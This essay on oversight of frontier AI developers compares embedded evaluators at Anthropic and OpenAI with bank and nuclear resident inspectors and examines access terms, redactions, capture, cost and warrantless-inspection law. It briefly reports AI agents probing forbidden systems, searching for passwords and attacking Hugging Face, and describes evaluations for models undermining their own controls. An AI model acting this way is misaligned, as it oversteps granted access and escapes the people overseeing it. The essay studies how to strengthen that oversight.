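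Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed on March 10, 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and were trying to take out another $100 billion the next.

The Federal Reserve's own review, which Vice Chair Michael Barr led and published that April, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average at similar banks. Examiners had sent six findings about its ability to raise cash in November 2021 and three about its management in May 2022. They lowered its rating that summer and began preparing an enforcement agreement, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed.

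Barr's review gives several reasons why examiners didn't act sooner:

- they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had long rated it satisfactory
- the bank moved into a group with stricter supervision when it passed $100 billion in assets, and the change of teams and long transition periods slowed them down
- decisions took a long time because staff sought consensus and kept gathering evidence even when the weaknesses were clear
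- staff said that changes in policy had put them under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof

The last reason needs some caution, because Barr was criticizing policies made under his predecessor, and the Federal Reserve was reviewing itself. The count of 31 doesn't depend on anyone's view of those policies. Examiners had access, legal powers, a list of problems and deadlines for fixing them, but the bank failed before they used their stronger powers.

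An AI oversight body could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what happens when a developer misses a deadline. For example, if a developer didn't repair a test environment on time, tests with network access would stop until it did, unless a named official gave a written reason to let them continue. Such a rule would sometimes halt harmless work, but officials would have to justify waiting, rather than having to justify acting as the examiners did in 2022.

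### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei had also called for mandatory outside testing in June, as The Decoder reported. Unlike the government agency he wanted then, embedded evaluators can't block a model, but they should see much more than the auditors Illinois will require, who come once a year.

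Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access in October, starting with METR, the nonprofit that had helped study the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

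Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also developing a middle level for evaluators who may publish without approval but see less than METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator and Hugging Face as a possible one. Hugging Face would bring useful experience because it is one of the few organizations that have investigated an attack by AI agents as the victim.

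### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this arrangement. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring agents. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it issued them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, but the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had cut, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

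In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. It announced four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for models that try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and ask whether training encourages this.
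- METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and plans a second assessment of the monitoring system.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

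Apollo's assignment relates most closely to what went wrong in the summer, because OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for probing forbidden systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that the team will also cover models used internally.

The access is still narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read selected evaluations and many transcripts from past runs. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

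If an OpenAI employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

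That reply is fair for a first attempt, but the missing messages between OpenAI's responders are a serious gap, because a transcript from June 27 would show what the agents did but not why nobody stopped them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, is more critical in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article notes that OpenAI describes METR's assignment as narrower than the one METR had proposed.

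### Who may publish, and who may warn a government

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR also took no money from Anthropic for a separate assessment from August to October, though it used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the companies still control much of what the public can read.

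About two and a half full-time staff worked on that assessment for 11 weeks, which included about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that removing this evidence makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would help competitors go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

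McCandlish has a point, because a recipe for faster AI development could increase the risk METR was measuring. But a regulator could have read the unredacted version in confidence. Readers of the public version mostly have to trust METR's judgment.

The terms of outside review are improving at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic under an older agreement that let the company veto the whole review, although it removed nothing. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted content. At OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce can now explain how redactions affect their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do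 in the summer.

Two of OpenAI's terms would still keep much from the public. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model, so if Transluce had discovered their behavior beforehand, it could have told OpenAI and a committee of its foundation's board, but not the public. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may reveal that it declined.

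Transluce's published terms also give it no way to take concerns to a government. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the board committee. The White House accord doesn't provide a way to reach a government either. METR can warn a government about Anthropic by publishing, but publication is a poor way to report a security hole that criminals could still use.

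An evaluator who warned officials in breach of an agreement with the company would have little protection in California, because SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors. A good agreement would let evaluators report an urgent danger in confidence to a named official without the company's permission. The company could require evaluators to notify it at the same time.

### Seeing a problem without the power to fix it

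Anthropic itself compares its arrangement to resident bank examination. The comparison works for access but not for what follows a finding.

| | Who chooses the inspectors | Who learns what they find | Who can force a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | The NRC | The NRC, the plant and usually the public | The NRC, through fines or a shutdown order |
| Bank examiners | The regulator | The bank and its regulators | The regulator, through orders or fines |
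| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic selects METR | Anthropic, and the public after redactions | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI selects Apollo | OpenAI, and the public after redactions | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI selects Transluce and approves its staff | OpenAI, its board committee and, for released models, the public | OpenAI |

A disagreement in November illustrates the difference. Anthropic's risk report for August assessed the danger from models that automate AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A bank examiner could have attached a deadline to such a finding, whereas METR could publish it. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish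 its own analysis in the following weeks.

Publicity puts some pressure on a company, particularly one that markets itself as safe. It would work less well on a developer whose customers don't care, or one that can remove the evidence that would have persuaded people.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests a public alternative, "continuous resident inspectors modeled after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission". Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, and wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development if they decide they must. The paper also lists mandatory reports, outside audits and staff interviews as options. It does not specify how many inspectors there would be or what they could order.

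Barnett gives a strong reason to have inspectors in place during training. Developers save many copies of a model across many chips as they train it, and they have no reliable way to prove that they have deleted every copy. If the model is catastrophically dangerous, an inspector who arrives after release is too late, and one who arrives after training may be too. The argument is weaker for a model like Heron, which searched for passwords, because its developers could still fix that before customers used it.

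Public inspectors would keep their right of entry even during a dispute with the company, and they could tell their agency about a danger the same day. But an administration that disliked a developer, as the White House disliked Anthropic, could use them for political ends by sending it more inspectors or having them look for embarrassing material. Congress could limit this by placing the inspectors in an agency whose leaders serve fixed terms and by requiring the same inspections at every developer.

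### Capture, scarce experts and cost

Inspectors who work inside a company may come to adopt the company's point of view. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it can happen without bribery. An inspector eats lunch with the staff, depends on them for explanations and may hope to be hired by the company. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. People he interviewed described examiners who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up, and one said that examiners were captured within weeks of starting on site.

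Rotating inspectors helps, and so do limits on moving between jobs. Federal law generally bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. OpenAI's rules for assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. AI companies also want such rules because they fear that evaluators will take their secrets to a competitor.

The AI evaluators also depend on the developers they evaluate for future work. Apollo has already done joint research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, so it may be judging methods it helped to test. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. METR takes no payment, but it needs invitations to do its work. If a public body chose the evaluators and paid them from a common fund that developers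 paid into, evaluators could criticize a developer without risking their next contract.

There may not be enough qualified people. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, helped study the Hugging Face attack and is negotiating a review of the British institute's July accident. If its methods miss a type of problem, all of these assessments could miss it. Jacob Krell, a security executive, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Software can search the logs for them, but METR's researchers have found that the AI agents they use for this make mistakes. A nuclear plant needs only a couple of resident inspectors partly because its design changes slowly and specialists visit to help.

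The federal tests for dangerous hacking skills are classified, so government inspectors would need a security clearance to see the results. Clearances can take months, and the government generally grants them only to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. Agencies would also struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay. A sensible team would mix a few cleared inspectors with others who could read logs and question staff without seeing anything classified.

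The cost would be modest for companies of this size. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, charging about $5 million a year for each reactor plus hourly fees for inspections. If a government put ten inspectors at each of six AI developers, and each inspector cost $500,000 a year including salary, equipment and support, the total would be $30 million a year, three times the budget of the US center that tests models. Each developer would pay $5 million a year, or 1% of revenue for a company just large enough to count as a large developer in California.

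Security could be the larger drawback, because each inspector's account gives thieves another way to reach a model. Inspectors could use only the company's machines, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI in the summer. But the company could then watch what they read, so the agency would need its own secure record of what they found.

### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. An inspector who wants to enter the private parts of a business normally needs the owner's consent or a warrant. Anthropic and OpenAI consented to their evaluators, but a law that forced government inspectors on a developer would raise the question of whether the inspectors need a warrant.

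The Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers went to a Brooklyn junkyard where Joseph Burger took cars apart, and asked to see his license and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They checked the identification numbers on the cars and found that some were stolen. The Court upheld the search under a state inspection law and set three conditions for such laws:

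- the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business
- inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work
- the law must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners what inspectors may look at and by limiting the time, place and scope of inspections

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception harder to use. A city ordinance let police read a hotel's guest register on demand, and a hotelkeeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because hotelkeepers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. The majority also rejected the claim that hotels are closely regulated. The Court had recognized only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. The majority found that running a hotel, unlike those businesses,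 poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

Frontier AI might qualify. After the summer of 2026, a government could easily argue that the industry poses a significant risk. It would be harder to argue that the industry is already closely regulated, because no federal law requires a license to train a model and the state laws are very new. A licensing law would strengthen the case, but a court could still decide that AI is more like hotels than mines.

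Inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the inspectors' daily presence could satisfy that condition, because an official who reads test logs every morning can't ask a judge for a new warrant each time. The argument is weaker for a single visit to look at old records, because a company that has to preserve them can wait a few days for a ruling.

Mine inspection is the best model. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and lets them do so without a warrant. The schedule leaves inspectors little room to single out one owner. If an owner refuses entry, the government seeks a court order instead of forcing its way in, so the owner gets a hearing.

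A careful AI statute would copy these features, and also include the review that the Los Angeles hotelkeepers lacked, in case a court refused to treat AI as closely regulated. It would need to do the following:

- apply the same inspection schedule to every developer above a published threshold
- list what inspectors may see, such as training and test logs, network records from test environments, safety assessments and the staff who handle alerts
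- exclude customers' conversations and legal advice, unless a judge approves access
- let the company challenge a demand before a judge within a day or two, without a penalty for asking
- require the company to preserve the disputed records until the judge rules

The right to a hearing would delay inspectors, but probably not enough to matter in most cases. If an inspector had asked for the package server's records on July 6, the day after OpenAI recognized the takeover, and OpenAI had objected, a judge's ruling within two days would still have left the inspector three days to read them before the attack on Hugging Face.
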